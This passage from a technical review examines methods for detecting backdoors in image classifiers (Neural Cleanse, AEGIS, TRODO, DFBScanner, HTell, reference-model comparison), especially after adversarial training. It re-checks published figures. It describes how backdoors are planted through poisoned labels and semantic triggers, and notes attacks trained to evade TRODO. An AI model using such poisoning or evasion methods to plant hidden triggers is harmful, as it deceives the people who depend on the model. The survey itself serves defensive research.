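$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} L\big(\theta,\;(1-m)\,x+m\,t,\;c\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i m_i$$

X is the set of clean images, and the network's parameters θ stay fixed. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class c. The second term is the size of the mask, weighted by λ. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the network assigns more than 99% of the altered images to class c. Unlike PGD, this search has to find a single pattern for all the images and make it as small as possible.

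The result is one mask size s for each class. To decide whether a class is suspicious, Neural Cleanse compares its mask size with the median size s̃:

$$A_c=\frac{|s_c-\tilde{s}|}{1.4826\cdot \mathrm{median}_k\,|s_k-\tilde{s}|}$$

Neural Cleanse flags a class if its anomaly index, A, is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

Suppose the ten classes have mask sizes of 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110, 115 and 12. The median is 101. The distances from it are 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9, 14 and 89, and their median is 6.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 9.6, so the last class has an index of 89 / 9.6, or about 9. No other class has an index above 1.5. If the index used the mean and standard deviation instead of medians, the last class would inflate the standard deviation and its own index would be less than 3.

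The factor 1.4826 makes the spread comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. In that case, roughly one in five clean ten-class networks would have a class that crosses the threshold by chance.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The table compares the mask sizes of the real and recovered triggers.

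| Network | Real trigger | Recovered trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the recovered pattern was in the right place and looked roughly like the real trigger. In the last two, the attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, and the recovered pattern was much smaller, looked different and was in another part of the image. The recovered pattern still made these networks assign more than 97.5% of images to the target class. Neural Cleanse can therefore identify the target class without finding the real trigger.

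The search is slow when there are many classes. It took 5.2 hours for the network with 1,283 classes, and Wang and colleagues estimate up to 17 days for the largest ones. Stopping early and completing the search for only 200 classes cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3. The full search on this network wrongly flagged 23 clean classes.

*TABOR* (2019), which presents an improved version of the search, reports that Neural Cleanse often missed backdoors in traffic-sign and ImageNet classifiers when the trigger's size, shape or position changed. Neural Cleanse also flagged a clean network as backdoored. A detection failure after adversarial training is therefore little evidence that the training caused it unless the same test succeeds after standard training.

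### Why the search might fail after adversarial training

Soremekun and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse is unsuitable for adversarially trained networks. Neural Cleanse searches for one small change that makes a network misclassify many images, and adversarial training makes the network resistant to small changes. They also argue that the sizes of the recovered triggers no longer follow the normal distribution on which the anomaly index is based.

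The test used two CIFAR-10 networks with the same dirty-label patch, one trained in the standard way and one adversarially. On the standard network, the target class had an index above 2. Fourteen searches on the adversarially trained network varied either the limit on the change (seven runs) or the step size (seven runs). The target class stayed below the threshold in all of them, with an index between 0.617 and 1.825.

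Most of the runs weren't close to the detection threshold, although the highest value looks like a near miss. The formula ensures that half of the classes score above about 0.67 and half below, whatever their sizes, so the target class's score of 0.679 with the default settings was ordinary. In 12 of the 14 runs, at least one clean class was further from the median than the target class, so a lower threshold might well have flagged clean classes too.

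All 14 runs used the same adversarially trained network, so they show that the settings did not cause the failure but provide little evidence about other triggers. The search also differed from the original Neural Cleanse. Soremekun and colleagues ran PGD on 100 random training images and measured the average change to an image. They describe no mask and no penalty for size. If PGD found a separate change for each image, as it usually does, it was searching for ordinary adversarial examples rather than one shared trigger. PGD also tends to make changes close to the maximum allowed size for every class, which makes it harder for one class to stand out.

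The same search flagged the target class in the standard network, so its design cannot fully explain why it failed on the adversarially trained network. But the original search might have done better there.

The argument about small changes also has a gap. A visible patch is far outside the training budget, and this one still worked on 82.6% of images. To reach 99%, Neural Cleanse would have to find a somewhat stronger pattern than the patch, but it isn't obvious why that pattern should be as large as the one for a class with no backdoor.

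### Why the trigger might become easier to see

Weng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They poisoned ImageNet networks using a complex watermark as the trigger, then tried to reconstruct it with Neural Cleanse. The pattern recovered from an adversarially trained network somewhat resembled the watermark, but Neural Cleanse did poorly on a standard network. Unlearning with the recovered pattern also worked better on the adversarially trained network.

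A likely reason is that the search follows the network's gradients, which trace visible shapes more closely after adversarial training, as seen in the saliency maps. The search can succeed in a standard network through faint, noise-like changes that don't look like the trigger, but in an adversarially trained network it should produce something recognisable. That could be the trigger or a feature of the target class, such as a bird's head.

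However, the labels again changed along with the training method and could explain the difference. The watermark triggered the backdoor on 96.3% of images in the standard network but only 49.7% in the adversarially trained one. A strong backdoor may respond to a fragment of the watermark, so a search for the smallest pattern would recover only that fragment. A weaker backdoor may need more of the watermark, so the recovered pattern would look more complete. Weng and colleagues also showed only one reconstructed trigger for each network and did not report an anomaly index.

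Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, avoided the problem with labels by making a finished network more robust without retraining it. Their method has four steps:

1. Add strong random noise to an image, remove it with a separate denoising network, and classify the result. Repeat this with new noise and take the most common answer.
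2. Alter some test images until this combined classifier gets them wrong, allowing changes large enough to see.
3. Look through the altered images for patches of unusual colour.
4. Cut out such a patch, or make a plain patch of the same colour, and test it as a trigger on the original network.

The combined classifier g in the first step is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k \; P\big(f(D(x+\eta))=k\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

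where f is the original network, D is the denoiser and η is the noise. Sun and colleagues set σ to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white. A change has to be large to affect the answer through so much noise, which is why the altered images show large patches of colour instead of faint patterns.

The six networks tested sorted ImageNet pictures into two or five classes, and the trigger was a colourful 30 × 30 patch. For every network, a patch chosen by eye from altered images worked better than the real trigger. The chosen patches succeeded on 68% to 100% of images, and the real trigger on 59% to 94%. Patches cut at random from the same altered images succeeded on only 8% to 20%, so choosing them by eye mattered. The chosen patches usually matched the trigger's colours but not its layout.

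Sun and colleagues also altered images to fool the original network without smoothing, and found only vague traces of the trigger. The network's parameters, the poison and the labels were the same with and without smoothing, so this comparison is better evidence than Weng and colleagues' that robustness itself can make a trigger visible. But the type of robustness matters. When Sun and colleagues added the noise without the denoiser, no obvious pattern appeared, perhaps because the network could not recognise such noisy images.

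In a user study, 15 people with basic knowledge of machine learning each judged 50 networks from TrojAI, a public collection in which about half of the networks have backdoors.

| What participants saw | Networks judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Altered images from the smoothed network | 89% |
| Altered images from the original network | 68% |
| Saliency maps | 52% |

Each group had only five people, but the gap between the smoothed and original networks is large. The patches participants made from the smoothed network's images worked on 97% of images in poisoned networks and 6% in clean ones. Participants could therefore check a suspected backdoor by testing the patch, without knowing what the real trigger looked like.

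The method is less convenient when the trigger blends in with the pictures. When Sun and colleagues tried a black and white patch on photographs of pandas, no distinctive patch of colour appeared, and the only hint of the trigger was that black areas tended to have straight edges. They obtained a working patch only by allowing much larger changes to the photographs. The method is also limited to patch triggers and does not apply directly to triggers that warp the picture or blend another one into it.

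The networks in these experiments learned their backdoors without adversarial training, although two of them started from adversarially trained parameters. The results therefore don't show how visible a trigger would be in a network trained adversarially on the poisoned images. But they suggest that the owner of a standard network can get some of the benefit of adversarial training without losing clean accuracy, by smoothing the network only while inspecting it.

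### Recovering the trigger and flagging the class

In this dispute, Weng and colleagues measured whether the search recovered the trigger, while Soremekun and colleagues measured whether the size of the change stood out from the sizes for other classes.

| Experiment | Recovered pattern | Size for the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, four ordinary patches | Similar to the trigger | Stood out |
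| Wang and colleagues, two triggers designed for particular neurons | Different appearance and position | Stood out |
| Soremekun and colleagues, adversarial training | Not compared with the trigger | Did not stand out |
| Weng and colleagues, adversarial training | Partly similar to the trigger | Not reported |
| Sun and colleagues, smoothing after training | Similar colours, different layout | Not measured |

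AEGIS, a detector by Soremekun and colleagues, relies on recovering the trigger. When they altered images until an adversarially trained network assigned them to the target class, the small square used as the trigger appeared in some of the images.

One reason the anomaly index can miss a backdoor is that the search fails to find the trigger. In the earlier example with ten mask sizes, if the search returned a mask of size 88 for the target class instead of 12, the index would fall from 9 to 1.3, and the recovered pattern would contain nothing useful.

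Now suppose the search finds the trigger, with a mask size of 12, but the other nine sizes are 40, 60, 75, 90, 100, 115, 130, 150 and 180. The target class still has by far the smallest mask, but the wider spread lowers its index to 1.6. A person looking at the recovered pattern might recognise it as a trigger, but the automatic test would label the network clean.

Adversarial training could widen the spread of trigger sizes across classes. If the network relies on visible features, some classes may need only a small distinctive object and others a whole background. This is speculation, but it would explain how the same network could have a recognisable trigger and an unremarkable index. If so, the owner should look at the recovered patterns, or test them on new images as Sun and colleagues did, rather than rely on their size. If the search failed to find the trigger, the owner will need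 a better search.

### Later reconstruction methods

In *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared their own detector with Neural Cleanse and four other reconstruction methods on many more networks. For each of five image datasets, the test set contained 160 clean networks and 160 with backdoors, 20 from each of eight attacks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. They reported results separately for standard and adversarially trained networks.

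| Method | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% | 47.4% |
| PT-RED | 52.0% | 49.1% |
| TABOR | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| ABS | 63.1% | 62.5% |
| K-Arm | 65.0% | 54.2% |

These figures are averages over the five datasets, for backdoors with a single target class. Mirzaei and colleagues report an average of 49.4% for Neural Cleanse after adversarial training, but their five results average 47.4%.

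Each average covers 1,600 networks, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 3.5 points. The drops for Neural Cleanse, TABOR and K-Arm are much larger, so adversarial training seems to make these methods less reliable. ABS was almost unaffected. It looks for individual neurons that can force a particular prediction and reconstructs the trigger from them, which may work better on adversarially trained networks than searching over pixels from the start.

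The low scores after standard training suggest that the methods were poorly suited to most of these attacks, even without adversarial training. Only one of the eight attacks puts the same small patch on every image. The others include WaNet's warp, blended pictures and triggers that vary with the image. A small mask cannot describe these triggers well. On the first round of TrojAI, where the triggers are patches, Mirzaei and colleagues measured 75.1% for Neural Cleanse and 91.3% for K-Arm. Their averages for adversarially trained networks don't show how well the methods find patches, which are the triggers that Soremekun and colleagues and Weng and colleagues disagree about.

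Some of the backdoors may also have been weak or absent after adversarial training. Gao and colleagues found that adversarial training can block both WaNet and blended triggers. If that happened in some of these networks, a method that correctly found no working backdoor would still be scored as wrong.

False alarms were a serious problem too. Mirzaei and colleagues also tested backdoors that send each class to a different target, for example cats to dogs and dogs to trucks. No single class stands out in such a network, so Neural Cleanse should miss the backdoor. Labeling every network clean would still score 50%, but Neural Cleanse scored only 23.1% after standard training and 17.7% after adversarial training. It must therefore have wrongly flagged at least 54% of the clean standard networks and 65% of the clean adversarially trained ones. Wang and colleagues had no false alarms on their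 clean networks, so the settings Mirzaei and colleagues used may not have suited the method.

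## Detecting a backdoor from features and unfamiliar images

Neural Cleanse and its successors detect a backdoor from the trigger they recover, and most of them became less reliable after adversarial training. Two detectors use other signs. AEGIS, by Soremekun and colleagues, looks for a second set of features inside one class. TRODO, by Mirzaei and colleagues, measures how easily a network becomes confident about out-of-distribution images, which are unlike anything in its clean training data.

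### How AEGIS works

After dirty-label poisoning, the training images labeled "bird" include real birds along with trucks, cats and ships that carry a sticker. Soremekun and colleagues argue that an adversarially trained network learns separate features for the two groups. A customer doesn't have the poisoned images, so their detection method, AEGIS, generates substitutes from the network itself.

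Like trigger reconstruction, this detection method relies on the recognisable shapes that appear when PGD alters a picture using an adversarially trained network. Some of the generated pictures should show bird-like shapes, and others should show the sticker.

AEGIS repeats four steps for every class c:

1. Take 500 random training images x₀ from any class, and alter each one to make the loss for class c as small as possible:

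$$x' = \underset{\|x'-x_0\|_2\,\le\,\rho}{\arg\min}\; L(\theta, x', c)$$

2. Pass the generated images and the clean training images of class c through the network, and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Reduce the activations of each image to a point on a plane with t-SNE.
4. Count the clusters with mean shift, and flag the class if there are more than two.

Here ρ limits the overall change to an image. A clean class should produce two clusters, one of real photographs and one of generated images, because the generated images exaggerate the features of the class. In a poisoned class, the generated images split into two groups, which makes three clusters.

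t-SNE estimates how likely any two images are to be neighbours, based on their activations, and then arranges the points so that neighbours stay together. It doesn't preserve distances between groups. Mean shift starts from each point y and repeatedly moves it to the average of the points nearby:

$$y \leftarrow \frac{1}{|N_b(y)|}\sum_{z\in N_b(y)} z$$

N_b(y) is the set of points within a distance b of y, where b is the bandwidth. Suppose six points lie on a line at 0, 2, 4, 30, 32 and 34. With a bandwidth of 5, the first three move to 2 and the others to 32, forming two clusters. With a bandwidth of 40, every point moves to 17, forming one cluster. AEGIS estimates the bandwidth from the data.

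The network's owner can also look at the generated images in each cluster. In a poisoned Fashion-MNIST network, one cluster showed sneakers and another showed the square patch used as the trigger.

### What AEGIS found

Soremekun and colleagues tested AEGIS on the 12 backdoored, adversarially trained networks from their comparison of attack success rates, and on three clean ones.

| Trigger | Networks flagged | Target class identified | Clean classes wrongly flagged |
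|---|---|---|---|
| One patch | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 27 |
| Two patches | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 27 |
| Fixed faint pattern | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 27 |
| Faint pattern made by an adversarial attack | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 27 |
| None | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 30 |

AEGIS flagged 11 of the 12 backdoored networks. It missed the MNIST network with the fixed faint pattern, whose trigger worked on 37.5% of images. AEGIS detected the same kind of trigger on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, where it worked even less often, so the backdoor's weakness can't fully explain the miss.

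One of the 11 successes is doubtful. In the MNIST network with the other faint pattern, AEGIS missed the target class and flagged a clean class instead, which still counted as detecting the network. If a detection has to identify the right class, the score is 10 out of 12.

The claim of no false positives is based on only three clean networks. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean networks would still correctly pass all three one time in eight. AEGIS also flagged at least one clean class in four of the six networks with faint patterns. The attacker had poisoned 30% of the training images for those networks, which may have disturbed other classes, so clean networks might cause fewer false alarms.

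Results also varied between runs. Soremekun and colleagues ran AEGIS five times on each of the six networks with patch triggers and found the backdoor in 27 of 30 runs. All three misses involved the two-patch trigger. When they varied the number of starting images between 200 and 800, AEGIS succeeded in 37 of 42 tests. They recommend at least 500 starting images and several runs, which is practical because each run takes five to nine minutes.

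Soremekun and colleagues also varied the limit ρ and found the backdoor in 53 of 54 tests, but these tests are weak evidence of how sensitive AEGIS is to the limit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can differ by at most √3072, or about 55, and the limits tested on CIFAR-10 ranged from 300 to 700. The search was therefore free to change the images completely in every test. The single miss came at the lowest limit for MNIST, 60, which is also larger than any possible change. It was probably another chance failure, although they suggest that the limit was too low.

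AEGIS depends heavily on t-SNE. When Soremekun and colleagues replaced it with principal component analysis, which projects the activations along straight lines, they found two clusters in every class and missed the backdoor in both CIFAR-10 networks they tested. t-SNE can make small differences easier to see, but it is also known to split one continuous group into what look like separate clusters.

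AEGIS failed on the one backdoored standard network tested, where every class again had two clusters. This makes sense if a standard network's gradients produce faint noise instead of recognisable objects. The owner of a standard network therefore can't use AEGIS, but in an adversarially trained network it may detect backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses.

All the poisoned images had wrong labels, so AEGIS remains untested on clean-label stickers, an attack that Weng and colleagues found becomes stronger with adversarial training. A bird with a sticker shares most of its features with other birds, so the network might not separate the two groups. AEGIS could also flag clean classes that have natural subgroups. For example, a class that contains both chicks and adult hens might form three clusters without any poison. The experiments used small ten-class datasets, which give little indication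 of how often this would happen.

### How TRODO works

TRODO doesn't look at individual classes. It relies on the network's confidence, the highest probability that it assigns to any class:

$$c_f(x)=\max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here f is the network and z_k is its output for class k. With ten classes, the confidence lies between 0.1 and 1, and it should be low for an image that belongs to none of the classes.

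A backdoored network learns to be confident whenever the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows. Mirzaei and colleagues confirmed this by adding known triggers to unfamiliar images, including pure noise. Backdoored networks became much more confident about these images than clean networks did. The researchers call the regions where this happens blind spots.

A defender doesn't know the trigger, so TRODO uses ten steps of PGD to search for changes that raise the confidence, hoping that they will have a similar effect. The score is the average rise over N unfamiliar images:

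$$S(f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(c_f(x_i^{*})-c_f(x_i)\big)$$

where x* is the altered version of x. If PGD raises the average confidence from 0.15 to 0.5 in one network and from 0.15 to 0.9 in another, their scores are 0.35 and 0.75, and the second network is more suspicious. TRODO doesn't need one pattern that works on every image, or a single target class.

TRODO detects backdoors much more accurately when the unfamiliar images are not completely different from the training data. In a test with different image collections, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 networks was 96.8% with STL-10, which contains photographs of similar objects, but 78.7% with the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST networks, accuracy was 94.6% with Fashion-MNIST and 70.9% with STL-10. If the defender has some clean images, TRODO creates unfamiliar ones by warping and rotating them and pasting pieces of them elsewhere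 until they no longer show a proper object. A variant called TRODO-Zero needs no clean images and instead distorts pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection of small photographs.

### Setting the budget and the threshold

If the perturbation budget is too small, PGD will barely affect any network, and if it is too large, even clean networks will become confident. TRODO sets the budget with a stand-in network g that is known to be clean:

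$$\epsilon=\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_g(x_i+\delta)\ge\gamma$$

With the usual γ of 0.5, this is the smallest change that makes the stand-in about 50% confident on average. A change of the same size should make a backdoored network more confident than that.

The threshold also comes from the stand-in. Mirzaei and colleagues calculate the rise in confidence for each unfamiliar image, convert it to −log(1 − S), and fit a normal distribution to the results. They then set the threshold τ so that the largest of 50 values from this distribution would stay below it 95% of the time:

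$$\tau=\Phi^{-1}\big(0.95^{1/50}\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the fitted distribution, and 0.95^(1/50) is about 0.999, so τ lies about three standard deviations above the mean. For a ResNet-18 with images from Tiny ImageNet, τ is 1.15, which corresponds to a rise in confidence of 1 − e^(−1.15), or 0.68. The published pseudocode presumably omits the logarithm by mistake, since it compares τ with S itself, which can't exceed 1, and every network would pass.

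Each new architecture needs its own stand-in. Mirzaei and colleagues list one budget and one threshold per architecture and dataset, which suggests they used the same values for standard and adversarially trained networks.

The results are sensitive to γ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 85.6% with γ at 0.4, 91.0% at 0.5 and 81.0% at 0.6. The default of 0.5 gave the best result on four of five datasets. If Mirzaei and colleagues chose this default after seeing such results, their main figures are somewhat optimistic.

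### Why the sign might survive adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered versions of its training images correctly, but not to stay unsure about altered versions of unfamiliar images, which have no correct label. Mirzaei and colleagues therefore expect that PGD can still raise an adversarially trained network's confidence on unfamiliar images.

The TRODO paper cites an experiment that used confidence to tell CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. An adversarially trained network was more confident about the CIFAR-10 image in 73.5% of pairs. After an attack with a budget of 8 altered both images, the figure was 17.4%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. This shows that adversarially trained networks are easy to mislead about unfamiliar images. But these networks had no backdoors, so the experiment doesn't test whether a backdoored network responds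 more strongly than a clean one, as TRODO requires.

Mirzaei and colleagues also prove a result about how much a small change of size α can increase a network's output. For a linear network, and for a simplified network with two layers, this increase R grows at least in proportion to the amount of poison and the size of the trigger:

$$R_\alpha=\Omega\!\left(\frac{m}{n}\,\|t\|\right)$$

Here m and n are the numbers of poisoned and clean training images, and t is the trigger. The proof assumes that the network minimises ordinary squared error, so it supports the general idea of blind spots but does not cover adversarial training.

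### TRODO and the older scanners

The best evidence that the sign survives comes from the benchmark in which Neural Cleanse and other reconstruction methods did poorly. It also includes four scanners of other kinds:

- FreeEagle searches for internal activations that favour each class, and flags a class whose output becomes unusually high.
- MM-BD starts from random images and tests how far each class can pull ahead of the others.
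- UMD reconstructs a trigger for each pair of classes and checks whether it also works on other pairs.
- MNTD trains a separate classifier on many clean and backdoored example networks.

The table gives the average accuracy over five datasets, first for ResNet-18 networks with standard training and then for those with adversarial training. Guessing would again score 50%. The averages are recalculated from the results for each dataset because the published average for MNTD after adversarial training is three points too high.

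| Scanner | One target class | Fall | A different target for each class | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0% → 47.4% | 7.6 | 23.1% → 17.7% | 5.4 |
| PT-RED | 52.0% → 49.1% | 2.9 | 31.8% → 27.1% | 4.7 |
| TABOR | 60.2% → 46.6% | 13.6 | 45.6% → 35.6% | 10.0 |
| ABS | 63.1% → 62.5% | 0.6 | 30.4% → 29.3% | 1.1 |
| K-Arm | 65.0% → 54.2% | 10.8 | 54.2% → 47.7% | 6.5 |
| MNTD | 58.1% → 51.7% | 6.4 | 23.8% → 21.1% | 2.7 |
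| FreeEagle | 76.3% → 72.3% | 4.0 | 58.9% → 55.4% | 3.5 |
| MM-BD | 79.3% → 62.1% | 17.2 | 48.7% → 37.2% | 11.5 |
| UMD | 75.4% → 58.0% | 17.4 | 76.1% → 57.7% | 18.4 |
| TRODO-Zero | 79.4% → 77.1% | 2.3 | 79.2% → 78.9% | 0.3 |
| TRODO | 90.7% → 87.3% | 3.4 | 87.5% → 86.0% | 1.5 |

TRODO had the highest accuracy in every column and lost little of it on adversarially trained networks. MM-BD and UMD worked fairly well on networks given standard training with one target class, but adversarial training removed more than half of their advantage over guessing.

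Mirzaei and colleagues describe TRODO's lead on adversarially trained networks as 24.8 points, which is its lead over ABS (62.5%). FreeEagle scored 72.3% in the same table, so TRODO leads the best older scanner by 15 points when there is one target class. When each class has a different target, the best older scanner is UMD, and TRODO leads it by 28 points.

The five scanners that performed best on standard networks can be compared by dataset. GTSRB contains German traffic signs, and PubFig contains faces of public figures.

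| Dataset and targets | FreeEagle | MM-BD | UMD | TRODO-Zero | TRODO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one | 80.2 → 72.9 | 85.2 → 65.4 | 81.1 → 61.2 | 80.9 → 79.3 | 91.2 → 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10, one | 82.0 → 73.2 | 77.3 → 57.8 | 77.5 → 54.7 | 82.7 → 78.5 | 91.0 → 88.4 |
| GTSRB, one | 81.0 → 82.3 | 79.6 → 65.2 | 81.4 → 68.2 | 84.8 → 83.3 | 96.6 → 93.2 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 73.2 → 66.9 | 88.5 → 74.0 | 69.0 → 56.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | 86.7 → 82.5 |
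| PubFig, one | 65.0 → 66.0 | 65.7 → 48.3 | 67.9 → 49.7 | 73.2 → 70.6 | 88.1 → 83.0 |
| MNIST, several | 79.8 → 75.2 | 54.3 → 40.4 | 82.5 → 61.9 | 82.1 → 80.8 | 90.0 → 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10, several | 54.9 → 50.2 | 49.4 → 35.1 | 74.6 → 60.1 | 80.4 → 77.3 | 89.3 → 87.5 |
| GTSRB, several | 55.2 → 52.9 | 57.9 → 44.0 | 84.2 → 64.5 | 83.8 → 88.6 | 92.6 → 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100, several | 56.5 → 52.7 | 40.7 → 32.3 | 70.6 → 49.9 | 74.8 → 72.3 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
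| PubFig, several | 48.0 → 46.1 | 41.2 → 34.1 | 68.7 → 52.3 | 75.0 → 75.4 | 83.2 → 80.9 |

Each figure is based on 320 networks, so TRODO's results could vary by up to about five points by chance. Most of its drops are smaller than that. UMD's results dropped by 13 to 23 points on every dataset.

Apart from TRODO, ABS and FreeEagle held up best. FreeEagle's result supports the idea that, on adversarially trained networks, searching among internal activations works better than searching over pixels. PT-RED's performance also dropped little, but it had hardly been better than guessing.

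TRODO also changes pixels, and Mirzaei and colleagues would attribute its success to the unfamiliar images it starts from. However, MM-BD starts from random images too, and it lost 17 points. The results may differ because MM-BD, like Neural Cleanse, looks for one class that stands out from the rest, whereas TRODO compares the whole network with a clean stand-in.

The adversarial training in this benchmark was mild, with a budget of 2. Weng and colleagues and Gao and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on backdoors changes with the budget, so TRODO might perform differently at the more common budget of 8. Mirzaei and colleagues also state that all earlier methods assumed standard training, and they leave AEGIS out of the comparison, so it is unknown whether TRODO or AEGIS works better on adversarially trained networks.

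An attacker who controls the training can try to hide the backdoor from TRODO. Mirzaei and colleagues trained backdoored networks with an additional loss meant to keep TRODO from detecting a difference between unfamiliar images before and after PGD. With one target class, TRODO's accuracy on adversarially trained networks fell only from 87.3% to 85.2%. With several targets, it fell from 86.0% to 74.1%. These attacks came from TRODO's developers, and others may find stronger ones.

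### TrojAI

Mirzaei and colleagues also tested TRODO on six rounds of TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Other people trained the networks in TrojAI, which makes them a useful check on the benchmark that TRODO's developers built themselves. The triggers include patterns of pixels and photo filters.

| TrojAI round | K-Arm | TRODO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3% | 86.2% |
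| 1 | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 78.1% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| 4 | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| 11 | No result | 61.3% |

K-Arm was slightly better than TRODO on average over the first five rounds, although it had trailed by 26 points on standard networks in Mirzaei and colleagues' own benchmark. The choice of triggers probably explains much of the difference, since K-Arm reconstructs patterns and most of the attacks in that benchmark don't use a fixed patch. TRODO took about two to three minutes per network in those five rounds, compared with 4 to 29 for K-Arm.

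These results do not distinguish standard from adversarially trained networks, so they can't confirm TRODO's large lead over K-Arm after adversarial training. The close results in TrojAI are a reason to test the two kinds of network separately.

The programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*) compares two general approaches to finding backdoors in trained models. Inspecting a model's parameters was fast and worked best on small models, but was much less effective on large, complex ones. Reconstructing the trigger took more computation and was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

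Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit some of these shortcuts as if they were planted triggers. This makes false alarms harder to count. If TRODO flags a clean network because a small change makes it overconfident, the network may still have a real weakness.

### Scanners from 2026

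Two recent scanners ignore the image altogether and examine only the last part of the network. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, present DFBScanner, which reads the parameters of the final layer. This layer turns an image's internal features h into one output per class:

$$z_i = w_i\cdot h + b_i$$

Suppose a trigger changes the features from h to h + δ. For the backdoor to work, the output for the target class t must then exceed the output for every other class j:

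$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot h+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)>0$$

On a picture of a truck, the first term is negative when j is "truck", because the network recognises the truck, so the other two terms have to outweigh it. Training on poisoned images can do this by enlarging the weights w_t in the direction of δ or by raising the constant b_t. DFBScanner combines several measures of such anomalies and compares them with the values expected of clean networks.

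*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes HTell, which feeds random features into the last part of the network. A clean network with ten classes might spread 1,000 random inputs fairly evenly over the classes. If a network classifies 600 of them as "bird", a backdoor may have enlarged the region that the network assigns to birds.

| | DFBScanner | HTell |
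|---|---|---|
| Backdoored networks tested | More than 5,000 | More than 6,000 |
| Architectures | 12 | 14 |
| Types of trigger or attack | 20 | 21 |
| Backdoored networks detected | 97.17% | 99.03% |
| Clean networks wrongly flagged | 0.95% | 2.11% |
| Average time per network | 1 millisecond | 12.69 milliseconds |

Both scanners are fast enough to check every model on a public platform, but at that scale even a low false-alarm rate means flagging many clean networks. If 100 of 100,000 networks had a backdoor, HTell would find about 99 of them but would also flag about 2,100 clean ones.

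The descriptions of the two benchmarks list many variations in datasets, architectures, triggers and ways of implanting the backdoor, but do not mention adversarial training, so the reported accuracy may not apply to adversarially trained networks. MM-BD and UMD had also looked reliable, but proved less so when Mirzaei and colleagues tested them on such networks.

These newer methods may keep working on adversarially trained networks, because a backdoor has to affect the final outputs however the network was trained, and neither method depends on the network's response to small changes in pixels. The greater risk may be false alarms. Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, and could also change the typical final layer of a clean network. A scanner calibrated only on standard networks might therefore flag a clean network simply because it was trained adversarially.

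## Comparing a suspect model with trusted reference models

An inspector who knows a model's training data and recipe can train several clean versions for comparison. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that poses as a customer. It sends a dataset and exact instructions to a company that trains models for others, then checks the model it gets back for a backdoor. Even an honest company can't repeat a training run exactly, because parallel computation introduces small random differences. The authority therefore has to distinguish these differences from the effects of a backdoor.

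Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority order an adversarially trained model, because they found backdoors easier to detect in such models. The loss of clean accuracy doesn't matter here, since nobody will use the model.

### Backdoors without an added pattern

The study looks for semantic backdoors, which respond to features that occur naturally in images. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used three such features in CIFAR images: green cars (30 images), cars with racing stripes (21) and cars in front of a vertically striped wall (12). Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, describe an attacker who labels the green cars as frogs without changing any pixels. The attacker can later trigger the backdoor with an ordinary photograph of a green car.

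For CIFAR-10, Berta and colleagues instead took a random group of related CIFAR-100 classes, for example fruit and vegetables, and gave all its images one CIFAR-10 label, such as "horse". Each group has 2,500 training images, so the horse class would grow from 5,000 images to 7,500. They poisoned Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, in the same way with images from another ImageNet class. In both cases, the backdoor worked on about 90% of the chosen images in the standard models.

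These backdoors avoid the conflict between labels that Manoj and Blum's proof relies on. CIFAR-10 contains no correctly labelled fruit, so a network can learn to label fruit as horses without misclassifying any clean image. Trigger reconstruction is also poorly suited to these backdoors, because there may be no small pattern that represents the whole category. As a side effect, many poisoned models also assigned unfamiliar pictures from other categories to the target class, which resembles the blind spots that TRODO looks for.

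### How the comparison works

The method has five steps:

1. Train 14 clean models with different random seeds, and 14 poisoned models with backdoors of the inspector's own choice.
2. Feed the same images to the suspect model and to each clean model, and measure how far their outputs differ on each image.
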